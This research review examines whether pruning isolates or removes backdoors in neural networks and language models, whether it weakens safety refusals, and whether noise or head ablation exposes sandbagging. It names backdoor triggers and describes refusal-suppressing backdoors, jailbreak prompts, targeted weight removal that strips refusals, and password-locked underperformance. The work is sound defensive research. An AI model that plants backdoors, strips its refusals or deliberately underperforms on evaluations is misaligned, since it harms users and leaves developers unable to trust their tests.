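The repeated retraining also limits what the pruning curve shows about where a backdoor is stored. The final subnetwork has been reset to an early state and retrained on the poisoned data dozens of times, not just cut down from the original network. The curve therefore shows that a tiny subnetwork can learn and carry a backdoor, but not that the original backdoor was already stored in those few weights. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, which aimed to erase the influence of particular training examples, rejects iterative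 magnitude pruning for a related reason. Of the pruning methods it compared, this one depended most on the training set and took the most computation.

The method therefore suits people who train a network on data that others collected and want to check the network before releasing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that model suppliers such as the Caffe Model Zoo could use it, but a repository that receives finished models would also have to ask for the training data. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get them from outside suppliers and have little or no access to the data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

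### Cost and untested attacks

Reaching 0.05% of the original weights takes about 34 rounds. A CIFAR-10 network trains for 200 passes through the data, so if each round repeats nearly the whole schedule, the tester needs around 6,900 passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning slows the process and say that larger networks will need a more efficient method. Removing 40% of the weights per round would at least halve the number of rounds, but it failed to produce a winning Trojan ticket. One-shot magnitude pruning did produce one, as did SNIP, which scores connections by their effect on the loss. Pruning in one shot could save much of the computation, although the Trojan score would still need data.

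Nearly all the triggers were small patches in a fixed position, which are among the easiest for Neural Cleanse to describe with a mask and a pattern. Chen and colleagues also tried WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. With the attack's random noise switched off, the trigger reconstructed from the subnetwork had a 96.7% success rate, compared with 40.1% for the one from the unpruned network. Reconstruction failed on both networks when the noise was left on. They did not test an attacker who expected this kind of inspection.

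No independent team seems to have published a replication. Chen and colleagues released their code with one trained network, the ResNet-20 with the coloured patch. As of March 2025, they had not updated the code since October 2022.

### Other ways to use the idea

Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) had earlier looked for signs of a backdoor in how pruning changed a network's accuracy, without trying to isolate the backdoor. In *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, they removed or altered groups of whole filters and measured accuracy on clean images after each change. They usually ranked the filters by the sum of their absolute weights, and took groups from different parts of the ranking, not only the smallest filters. They then used a linear formula, fitted to networks already known to be clean or backdoored, to predict from the accuracies whether a network had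 a backdoor.

The method took less than a minute per network and correctly classified 69.7% of 1,000 networks in one TrojAI dataset and 82.4% of 1,104 in another, where guessing would give 50%. The 69.7% is an average across network designs, using the best of many settings for each, so the method would probably do worse on new networks. It needs clean images and a collection of labelled networks for comparison, but unlike *Quarantine*, it does not need the training data.

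Later methods still isolate the backdoor but no longer rank by magnitude. One example is the inverse mask of Dunnett and colleagues. Another is from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their versions to a server. In *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Luo and Chow (2024) had the server train each submitted model to misclassify a small set of clean images. They then ranked neurons or channels by how much their weights changed, kept those that changed most as a small backdoor subnetwork, and reconstructed the trigger from it. This used 85% less graphics memory and was at least five times faster than reconstructing triggers from the full models. They applied the method to both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

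In language models, researchers have isolated backdoors only by using more information than a defender usually has. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two masks on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, one for the backdoor and one for everything else. The backdoor circuit they found made up 0.42% of the components considered, and removing it cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% while keeping over 99% of the model's general ability. This supports the view that a very small part of a large transformer can carry a backdoor. But training the masks requires inputs that contain the trigger, so the method can't discover a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

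Backdoors in language models may also outlast general ability under heavy pruning. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that changes a model's sentiment reached success rates of 61–81% at 90% sparsity, when general knowledge had fallen to chance. A tester would still have to recover the trigger, which is much harder in text than in images because a search can adjust pixels gradually but has to replace whole words. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

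## Does pruning remove backdoors from language models?

Pruning often lowers the success rate of a backdoor in a language model, but it usually also removes much of the model's general ability. The broadest test is *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026 with roughly 800 backdoored chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Removing half of a model's attention heads or MLP layers (the layers that process each word between attention steps) weakened one type of backdoor faster than it weakened general knowledge, and another type at about the same rate as knowledge.

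### Attack success and lost knowledge

The experiment is based on an idea similar to the one behind fine-pruning. A backdoor comes from brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, so it might occupy only a small circuit. Pruning could destroy that circuit before it destroys the model's general ability, which should be spread across many parts of the network because it comes from training on huge amounts of varied text.

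*ToxScreen* tried five kinds of pruning at 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity. Two removed the individual weights with the smallest magnitudes, one using a single threshold for the whole model and the other using a separate threshold for each layer. A third removed individual weights at random. The other two removed whole attention heads or whole MLP layers, but the paper gives no ranking score for either.

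The published results cover two types of backdoor. Refusal suppression makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, for example when the word "pls" appears in the prompt. Sentiment steering makes it answer ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58, or 0.33 above chance. A fall to 0.44 leaves 0.19 above chance, which is 58% of the original margin, although the raw score is still 76% of the original.

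| Backdoor | Removed (50%) | Attack success | Share kept | MMLU after pruning | Share kept, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression | Individual weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Sentiment steering | Heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

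Removing MLP layers gives the best support for the idea that pruning weakens backdoors more than it reduces a model's knowledge. The refusal-suppression backdoor kept a third of its success, while the models kept more than half of their knowledge. Removing attention heads produced only a small gap between the two. Removing individual weights nearly eliminated the attack but left the models only slightly better than guessing. For sentiment steering, there was no gap.

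The starting rate of 21% is low because it is an average that includes many backdoors that barely worked. The strongest refusal-suppression backdoor in each of the six base models succeeded on between 22% and 82% of harmful requests. The same models complied with between 0% and 45% of requests that had no trigger, so some of the 21% probably didn't come from the backdoors. A fall in this average doesn't show whether pruning disabled the strong backdoors.

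The rise in the sentiment backdoor's success rate at 90% sparsity, where MMLU fell to chance, is also hard to interpret. The backdoor may have survived after the model lost its other abilities. But the judge, another language model, only checks whether an answer sounds dramatically negative. A badly damaged model might produce text that the judge labels negative with or without the trigger, and *ToxScreen* doesn't report how often this happens without the trigger after pruning.

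### Why a fall in attack success may not mean removal

A refusal-suppression attack succeeds only if the model complies with the request and writes a usable answer. Pruning can damage the model's ability to write usable answers without reducing how often it complies. Suppose the trigger makes a model comply with 80% of harmful requests and every answer is usable, so the attack success rate is 80%. If the pruned model still complies with 80% but only a quarter of those answers make sense, the measured rate falls to 20%, even though the trigger suppresses refusals as well as before. Fine-tuning the model later to restore its writing might also restore the attack.

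Careful scoring doesn't solve this problem. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made a model mention a particular company, and used a second model to reject garbled answers that contained the name. This keeps nonsense from counting as a successful attack, but it also means that a model too damaged to write coherently scores as if its backdoor had been removed.

### Wanda, fine-tuning and quantization

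In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat with Wanda, which ranks individual weights by their size times that of their inputs. They removed four weights from every block of eight, using Wikipedia text as calibration data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 clean examples and, separately, rounded the weights to 4 bits (quantization). *AutoBackdoor* compared Wanda with fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B but did not test quantization.

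The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five ways of choosing and placing the trigger.

| Study | Backdoor | No defence | Wanda | Fine-tuning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | Refuse ordinary requests | 84.1% | 27.2% | 38.0% | 81.5% |
| *BackdoorLLM* | Comply with harmful requests | 84.2% | 85.7% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| *AutoBackdoor* | Recommend McDonald's | 96.7% | 70.7% | 73.6% | – |
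| *AutoBackdoor* | Call McDonald's an AI company | 99.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | – |

Wanda did best against the backdoor that makes the model refuse. It beat fine-tuning on average, but not for every trigger. When the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", the backdoor still worked 22.0% of the time after Wanda and 70.1% after fine-tuning. For the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the rates were 29.5% and 11.2%. Wanda also raised the models' average perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9, while fine-tuning left it unchanged.

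None of the three treatments had any real effect on the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM* lists an undefended rate of 96.1% beside these results, which would imply that pruning lowered the rate by about ten points. But the figures in that column are identical to the paper's results for the sentiment misclassification task. Its undefended results for harmful requests average 84.2%, slightly below the rate after Wanda.

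*BackdoorLLM* suggests that a fixed refusal is easier to disrupt than varied answers to harmful requests. Alternatively, pruning may have made the model less likely to refuse requests in general. That would lower the success rate of a backdoor that causes refusals and raise the success rate of one that suppresses them, even if the model's response to the trigger had not changed. The pruned model's success rates without the trigger would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't report them.

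The backdoors in *AutoBackdoor* came from 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. After pruning with Wanda, they still worked 66–89% of the time, depending on the task and trigger. General answer quality, which GPT-4 scored out of 10, fell only from about 6.9 to 6.6. Each success rate is based on only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points between Wanda and fine-tuning mean little.

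### Where Wanda appeared to work

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report much larger effects. They planted four refusal-suppressing backdoors in each of five chat models, then tested the models on 712 harmful requests. They also measured ability with HumanEval, a set of programming problems where guessing scores almost nothing. The table shows averages over the four backdoors before and after pruning with Wanda.

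| Model | Attack success | Share kept | HumanEval | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% → 20.9% | 25% | 11.3% → 4.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% → 37.0% | 46% | 49.0% → 2.2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% → 25.6% | 85% | 45.9% → 43.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% → 32.5% | 48% | 74.8% → 45.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5% → 33.3% | 52% | 80.8% → 39.2% | 48% |

In most of these models, attack success and programming ability fell by similar proportions. The comparison is clearest in Gemma-2-9B, which kept at least 90% of its programming score with three of the four backdoors. Attack success for those three averaged 32.9% before pruning and 33.9% after. With the fourth, attack success fell from 21.4% to 0.6%, but the model's score on everyday instructions also fell, from 74.8% to 1.7%, so it had almost stopped giving useful answers to anything.

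However, the loss of programming ability can overstate how much pruning damaged a model overall. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all its ability to program, but its average score on everyday instructions fell only from 73.9% to 67.2%. If writing harmful instructions is more like everyday conversation than like programming, Wanda may have weakened that model's backdoors by more than the loss of ability explains.

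The Llama-2-7B result also contradicts *BackdoorLLM*. Both studies used "Discussing OpenAI" as a trigger for harmful answers in this model. After pruning with Wanda, the attack success rate was 81.8% in *BackdoorLLM* and 18.8% in the tests by Li, Han and colleagues. Their scoring may explain part of the gap, because they counted an attack as successful only if one classifier judged the answer unsafe and another confirmed that it carried out the request. If a damaged model complied but wrote something useless, its answer would not count as a success under this scoring, though it might under a looser one. The studies also used different training examples and test requests.

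### Removing attention heads

Some defenders have tried to find and remove the attention heads that respond to a trigger. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of choosing which heads to remove from a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

One backdoor was triggered by sentences with a subordinate clause, a comma, and then the main clause. The other was triggered by text rewritten in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative reviews with the trigger as positive. The table gives the share of these reviews that it classified as positive, averaged over repeated runs.

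| Treatment | Heads removed | Structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | None | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based | Smallest error gradient for the head's key weights | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with sparsity penalties | Same score, with training that also shrinks weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise | Lowest variance within each layer | 37.4% | 33.0% |
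| Random ensemble | Random, combining several pruned models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually lowest variance, sometimes random | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |

All the treatments kept accuracy on ordinary reviews between 91% and 93%. The gradient-based method removes heads until accuracy on clean validation data falls below 85%. It then restores the most important heads from the last step and fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data.

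Choosing heads by a score helped somewhat. The best strategy for each trigger beat random removal by 5.8 and 4.2 percentage points. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, without removing any heads, came within 1.6 points of the best strategy for the structure trigger and 0.1 points for the style trigger. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The best strategy differed between the two triggers, so a defender would not know in advance which to use.

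Chapagain and colleagues don't report how often a BERT model without a backdoor makes the same mistakes. Rewriting a review as poetry could confuse any classifier, so the remaining 28–32% may include many ordinary errors.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why removing attention heads works better against some triggers than others. When the trigger is a single word, certain heads direct most of their attention to it, and PURE, an earlier head-pruning method, looks for this abnormal focus. When the trigger is a whole sentence or a sentence structure, attention spreads over many words and no head stands out as clearly.

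Jin and colleagues found a different sign in backdoored versions of Llama 2. When the trigger was present, many heads attended to the input in almost the same way. The team compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are exactly proportional. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, the 99th percentile of similarity rose from 0.885 on clean inputs to 0.972 on triggered ones. The strategies that Chapagain and colleagues tested scored heads on clean data, where this change would not appear. Jin and colleagues retrained the suspicious heads to behave more like the others instead of deleting them.

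Head removal did much more harm in models that generate text. Li, Han and colleagues applied PURE and the gradient-based method to their five chat models. Average attack success fell from 65.2% to about 31% with either method, but the average score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 52.4% to 10.8% with PURE and 15.6% with the gradient-based method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still succeeded 58.9% of the time after PURE, while the HumanEval score was only 0.6%.

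### Weakening the neurons that respond to the trigger

Critical neuron isolation pruning, the defence that Li, Han and colleagues proposed, first searches for a working trigger. It starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps in other tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), looking for a string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain the recovered trigger with its average on normal prompts, which include both harmless requests and harmful ones without the trigger. One rule selects neurons with positive averages for which

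A(trigger) − A(normal) > η and [A(trigger) − A(normal)] / A(normal) > λ

For Llama-3.1-8B, η was 1.5 and λ was 0.25. A neuron that averages 4 on normal prompts and 6 with the trigger is selected, because the difference of 2 exceeds η and the relative increase of 0.5 exceeds λ. A neuron that rises from 10 to 12 has the same difference but is not selected, because its relative increase is only 0.2. In some parts of the network, a second rule selects neurons whose average changes sign and shifts by more than η.

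The defence then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1. It selects about 0.1% of neurons on average, and the selection doesn't depend on the size of their weights. The table gives averages over the five models and four backdoors, tested with the original triggers.

| Treatment | Attack success | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 52.4% |
| Critical neuron isolation pruning | 2.5% | 50.8% |
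| Wanda | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning on safety examples | 22.6% | 31.8% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 52.3% | 50.0% |

This is much stronger evidence of selective removal than the results for Wanda or attention heads, because attack success fell almost to zero while programming ability hardly changed. The method also reduced average attack success on the larger Llama-2-70B from 56.5% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning was competitive on Qwen3-8B, leaving 3.1% attack success and a HumanEval score of 73.2%, but it almost destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's ability to program.

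Despite its name, the method shrinks the weights of the selected neurons instead of setting them to zero, as ordinary pruning would. Zeroing them badly damages the model. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the weights by 0.1 left a HumanEval score of 47.9%, close to the original 48.9%, while setting them to zero reduced it to 0.5%. The same happened in Qwen3-8B, which scored 79.3% with a multiplier of 0.1 and 0.9% with zero. The neurons that respond strongly to the trigger are evidently also essential for ordinary tasks, unlike the dormant neurons that fine-pruning was designed to delete.

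The tests also used information that a real defender would lack. The search kept a recovered trigger only if its success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's. The recovered strings were mostly gibberish, with no obvious connection to the planted phrases. They may have been general ways of getting past the model's refusals, although weakening the neurons that responded to them also stopped the planted triggers.

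### Measuring a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender must first find the trigger to check whether pruning has worked. In *ToxScreen*, three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger. Trying tokens one at a time ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added it to the list of about 24,000 candidates. A defender's list might not contain the right phrase, and a list of words can't cover triggers that are writing styles.

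A high attack success rate doesn't prove that a defender has found the planted trigger. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. A backdoor can also respond to inputs that the attacker never used in training. After training with phrases about Joe Biden, Llama-3.1-8B reached attack success rates of up to 97% with the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Li, Han and colleagues found that the fragment "agic" worked on 52% of requests in a Llama-2-7B model whose full trigger, "BadMagic", worked on 70%. A test after pruning should therefore include variants of the trigger and a new search for other triggers.

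Researchers who plant their own backdoors know the trigger and can run better controls, such as removing the same share of weights or heads at random. If random removal lowers attack success just as much for the same loss of ability, the score used to rank the weights or heads did not help locate the backdoor. *ToxScreen* included random pruning of individual weights, but it gives one figure for random and magnitude pruning combined. The fall to 2% therefore doesn't show that small weights carried the backdoor.

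Another control is a clean twin, a model with the same fine-tuning except for the poisoned examples. Researchers should prune both models in the same way and test both with the trigger. Suppose attack success falls from 80% to 30% in the backdoored model but rises from 10% to 25% in its twin, because pruning has weakened refusals in general. The difference between the models falls from 70 points to 5, so most of the remaining harmful answers have little to do with the backdoor. If the twin had stayed at 10%, the difference would be 20 points. *ToxScreen* trained a clean twin for each configuration, but reports pruning results only for the backdoored models.

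The third control is a capability score that measures the skill the attack needs. MMLU mainly tests whether a model can choose the right option, while a harmful answer may require several coherent paragraphs. For refusal suppression, researchers could check whether the pruned model can still write harmless instructions of similar length and difficulty. They should run these tests on the pruned model even if the original seemed safe, since attackers can also build behaviour that pruning activates. None of these studies reports all three controls for its pruning results.

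## Does pruning reveal behaviour that training had suppressed?

Pruning can weaken a chat model's refusals, but the amount of pruning needed depends on which weights are removed. Removing the smallest 20% of weights barely changed how often three ordinary chat models answered harmful requests. In another model, removing under 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in refusals, left it refusing fewer than 10% of such requests. The closest evidence on hidden skills comes from adding random noise to weights. Noise recovers some of the hidden ability in models told to underperform, but much less in models trained to do so.

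### Why suppression might fail first

The training that teaches a language model to refuse requests is brief compared with its initial training and changes most weights only slightly. If this training blocks an ability without removing it, damage to the weights might undo the block before it destroys the ability.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that suppressed behaviour is often easy to restore. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmless examples made it stop refusing 53% of harmful requests, and 50 examples raised this to 91%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in models that had been trained to do badly on a test.

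Suppression that a little further training can undo may still survive pruning, because training pushes the weights in a useful direction, while magnitude pruning deletes whichever weights are small. If the changes that taught a model to refuse are spread evenly over its weights, pruning 20% of the weights deletes about a fifth of those changes. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned skills became noticeably worse only after they deleted 30–40% of the changes without rescaling the rest. They restored the original values instead of setting weights to zero, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that refusals should mostly survive 20% pruning and might not survive 50%.

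### Refusals after ordinary pruning

Egashira and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on ordinary chat models as a baseline for their attack, in which pruning triggers planted behaviour. They asked each model 300 harmful questions, and another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5. Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all removed individual weights. Magnitude pruning ranked them by size alone, while the other two also took account of the inputs.

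| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 20% | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 14.3 | 18.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 17.0 |

Magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity raised the number of harmful answers from 23 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 22 to 27 in Llama3.1-8B, and lowered it from 9 to 8 in OLMo-2-7B. Wanda and SparseGPT also had little effect at 20%, so the low sparsity probably matters more here than how each method ranks the weights. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest 20% contribute only about 0.4% of the sum of the layer's squared weights, and the smallest half contribute about 7%.

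Egashira and colleagues left out magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity because it ruins some models even without an attack. Their results therefore don't show how it affects refusals at that sparsity, where the other methods began to weaken them.

Refusals also did not consistently fail before general ability did. After Wanda removed half its weights, OLMo-2-7B lost nearly a fifth of its average score on the five ability tests but gave only two more harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B lost a similar share of its score, and its harmful answers almost tripled. Under the 2:4 pattern, harmful answers rose sharply in all three models, but Qwen2.5-7B also lost almost half its score.

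The scoring may miss some lost refusals, because a model that answers a harmful question with nonsense gets a low score for harmfulness. But the 2:4 pattern also made the models refuse more harmless questions. With Wanda, these refusals rose from 0.4% to 4.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.5% to 1.8% in Llama3.1-8B and from 2.5% to 6.9% in OLMo-2-7B. The models seem to have become worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, since refusals of both kinds should have fallen if pruning had simply removed a block on answering.

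### When pruning increased refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported in *Pruning for Protection* that moderate pruning made some models harder to misuse. They placed 225 harmful tasks inside ten jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, for example by telling the model to play a character with no restrictions. They used Wanda to remove individual weights from the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models.

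Pruning raised LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task, with the peak at 20% sparsity. At 30%, the model refused less often than it had before pruning. Vicuna 1.3's refusal rate rose moderately, but that of Mistral Instruct v0.2, which had refused least before pruning, did not rise. Hasan and colleagues counted an irrelevant or inadequate attempt at a task as a successful jailbreak, so the extra refusals were not just broken answers. LLaMA-2 Chat's MMLU score fell by less than a point at 20% sparsity.

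Hasan and colleagues' other tests give weaker support. When they put requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into the same jailbreaks, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. They also ran an automated search for text that would get past the model's refusals. It succeeded on four of ten requests for the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity and four again at 40%. The result at 30% is based on only ten requests and is the best of four comparisons, though they call it statistically significant.

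Much of the apparent conflict with Egashira and colleagues comes from comparing different amounts of pruning. At 20% sparsity with Wanda, Egashira and colleagues' Llama and OLMo models also gave fewer harmful answers, but only by two questions each. The large increases in harmful answers came at 50%, and Hasan and colleagues had already seen refusals weaken at 30%. Hasan and colleagues also removed much less of the network because they pruned only the attention layers. These layers hold about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B's main blocks, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes about 7% of the blocks' weights.

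Differences in the prompts may explain the rest. Egashira and colleagues asked their harmful questions directly, while Hasan and colleagues surrounded each task with text meant to distract the model from it. Pruning reduced that distraction. A larger share of the attention from the harmful task's words went to other words in the task rather than to the surrounding text, and this share also peaked at 20% sparsity. Light pruning may therefore have weakened the jailbreaks without strengthening the refusals. Researchers could test this by giving the same pruned models each task with and without the jailbreak text.

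### How few weights refusals depend on

Wei and colleagues asked whether a small set of weights supports refusals but not ordinary skills. They estimated how much removing individual weights from two Llama-2 chat models would affect refusals and, separately, ordinary answers. They then removed under 3% of the weights, choosing those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. This raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse from 0% to over 90%.

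Pruning may have considerably reduced the model's general ability, which Wei and colleagues describe as largely unaffected. Its average accuracy on six tests was 58% before pruning, and they report that it stayed above 50% afterwards. Three of the tests have two possible answers per question and three usually have four, so guessing would average about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove nearly two fifths of the margin above guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so some of the successes may have been useless answers.

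Simply removing the weights that mattered most for refusals cut average accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that support refusals are therefore also essential for ordinary language. Removing weights at random did not separate refusals from language ability either. Removing only 10% of them lowered accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals.

These results show that pruning carefully selected weights can remove refusals with a moderate loss of ability, but they don't show that magnitude pruning would do the same. Each weight's score was its value multiplied by the slope of the error for that weight, so a small weight with a steep slope could score higher than a large one. Magnitude pruning would remove the selected weights early only if they were also small.

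Wei and colleagues' study may also help explain why Hasan and colleagues got their best results from pruning attention layers alone. It found that the weights important for refusals overlapped more with those important for ordinary answers in attention layers than in MLP layers. Wanda is designed to keep the weights that matter for ordinary text, so in attention layers it may also keep many of the weights important for refusals. Neither study tested this explanation.

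Freezing the weights behind refusals does little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights that mattered most for refusals, then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples. The model still failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when they froze nothing. They suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

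### Adding noise to find hidden skills

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer who relies on the test might then release the model without realising how dangerous it is. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should rarely improve the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can, but in a sandbagging model it might raise the score by disrupting the underperformance before it damages the model's abilities.

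They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

If a model scores 30% without noise and 45% at the best noise level, its ratio is 1.5. Tice and colleagues found that noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, while ordinary models tended to get worse. But the ratio is biased upward, because choosing the best of many noisy results can give a value above 1 even if noise does not help on average.

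Taylor and colleagues tested the idea on harder cases. In their auditing game, one team trained five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging, without knowing how the models had been trained. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The investigators classified one model correctly at first, and classified two correctly once they could train the models.

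The investigators did not use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and used a more structured kind of noise than Tice and colleagues had. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. Those ratios would raise a score of 60% to about 65.6% and 62.3%. The difference was statistically significant, but it was inconsistent from task to task and too small to distinguish a sandbagging model from one that had not been prompted or trained to do its best. Models that had only been told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2.

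### Models told to underperform and models trained to

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested noise on four newer models. They told the models to underperform on MMLU and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They chose the noise level using separate questions whose answers they knew.

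| Model | MMLU, no noise | MMLU, noise | WMDP, no noise | WMDP, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 30.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 14.5% | 24.7% |

Noise worked well on Qwen3-32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly worse. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on WMDP from 14.5% to 24.7%, but that doesn't necessarily mean it recovered any knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 14.5% must be avoiding some correct answers, and noise that merely scrambled its choices would raise the score to about 25%. The MMLU score rose well above guessing on average, but it varied widely between the five trials.

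Noise was much less effective on models trained to underperform. Researchers often build these as password-locked models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a secret word. In two password-locked Mistral models, accuracy with noise was about 16%. Putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt gave 57.8% and 51.4%, so the models had the ability but noise didn't recover it. Two other Mistral models were trained further to make their internal activations differ when the password was missing. With noise, they got almost every question wrong.

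Adding noise to the activations instead of the weights gave a similar contrast. In *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, noise clearly helped Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt told it to do arithmetic like a toddler and it had to answer without working through the problem. Noise did not improve a password-locked mathematics model under the usual settings, and improved it only slightly when answers were sampled more randomly.

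Trained underperformance may depend on a mechanism too specific for random damage to disrupt. In an experiment described in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), shifting the activations of password-locked models along one particular direction recovered 99% of the hidden performance in one Mistral-7B model and 94% in another, while shifting them in a random direction recovered almost none.

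### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues also removed parts of the network instead of adding noise. They measured how strongly the outputs of attention heads were correlated when a model answered honestly and when it was told to underperform. They ranked the heads by how much their correlation with related heads had weakened, and set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero.

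Switching off the selected heads raised the underperforming Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU from 24.3% to 53.0%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27.3% to 64.8%. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 22.4% and 27.1%. When the models answered honestly, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Deleting part of a network can bring out a skill that the model was told to hide, if the ranking identifies the right part.

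Niyigaba and colleagues' method differed from ordinary structured pruning by switching the heads off only at the last token of the prompt and ranking them without using the size of the weights. To rank the heads, they needed examples of the model both performing well and underperforming. In the models trained to underperform, they used a partly written answer to draw out better performance. Switching off the selected heads then added at most 1.4 points to what prompting alone achieved.

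### Has anyone tried magnitude pruning?

No published study appears to have tested whether magnitude pruning reveals sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists five proposed ways to detect it, including adding noise to the weights, but none uses pruning.

The noise results are a poor guide to what pruning would do. In a layer whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, removing the smallest half changes the layer by the same total squared amount as adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.011. But noise moves every weight, including the largest, in either direction, while pruning only sets the smaller half to zero, moving each by at most 0.027. If underperformance depends on a few large weights, noise might disrupt it while magnitude pruning leaves it intact.

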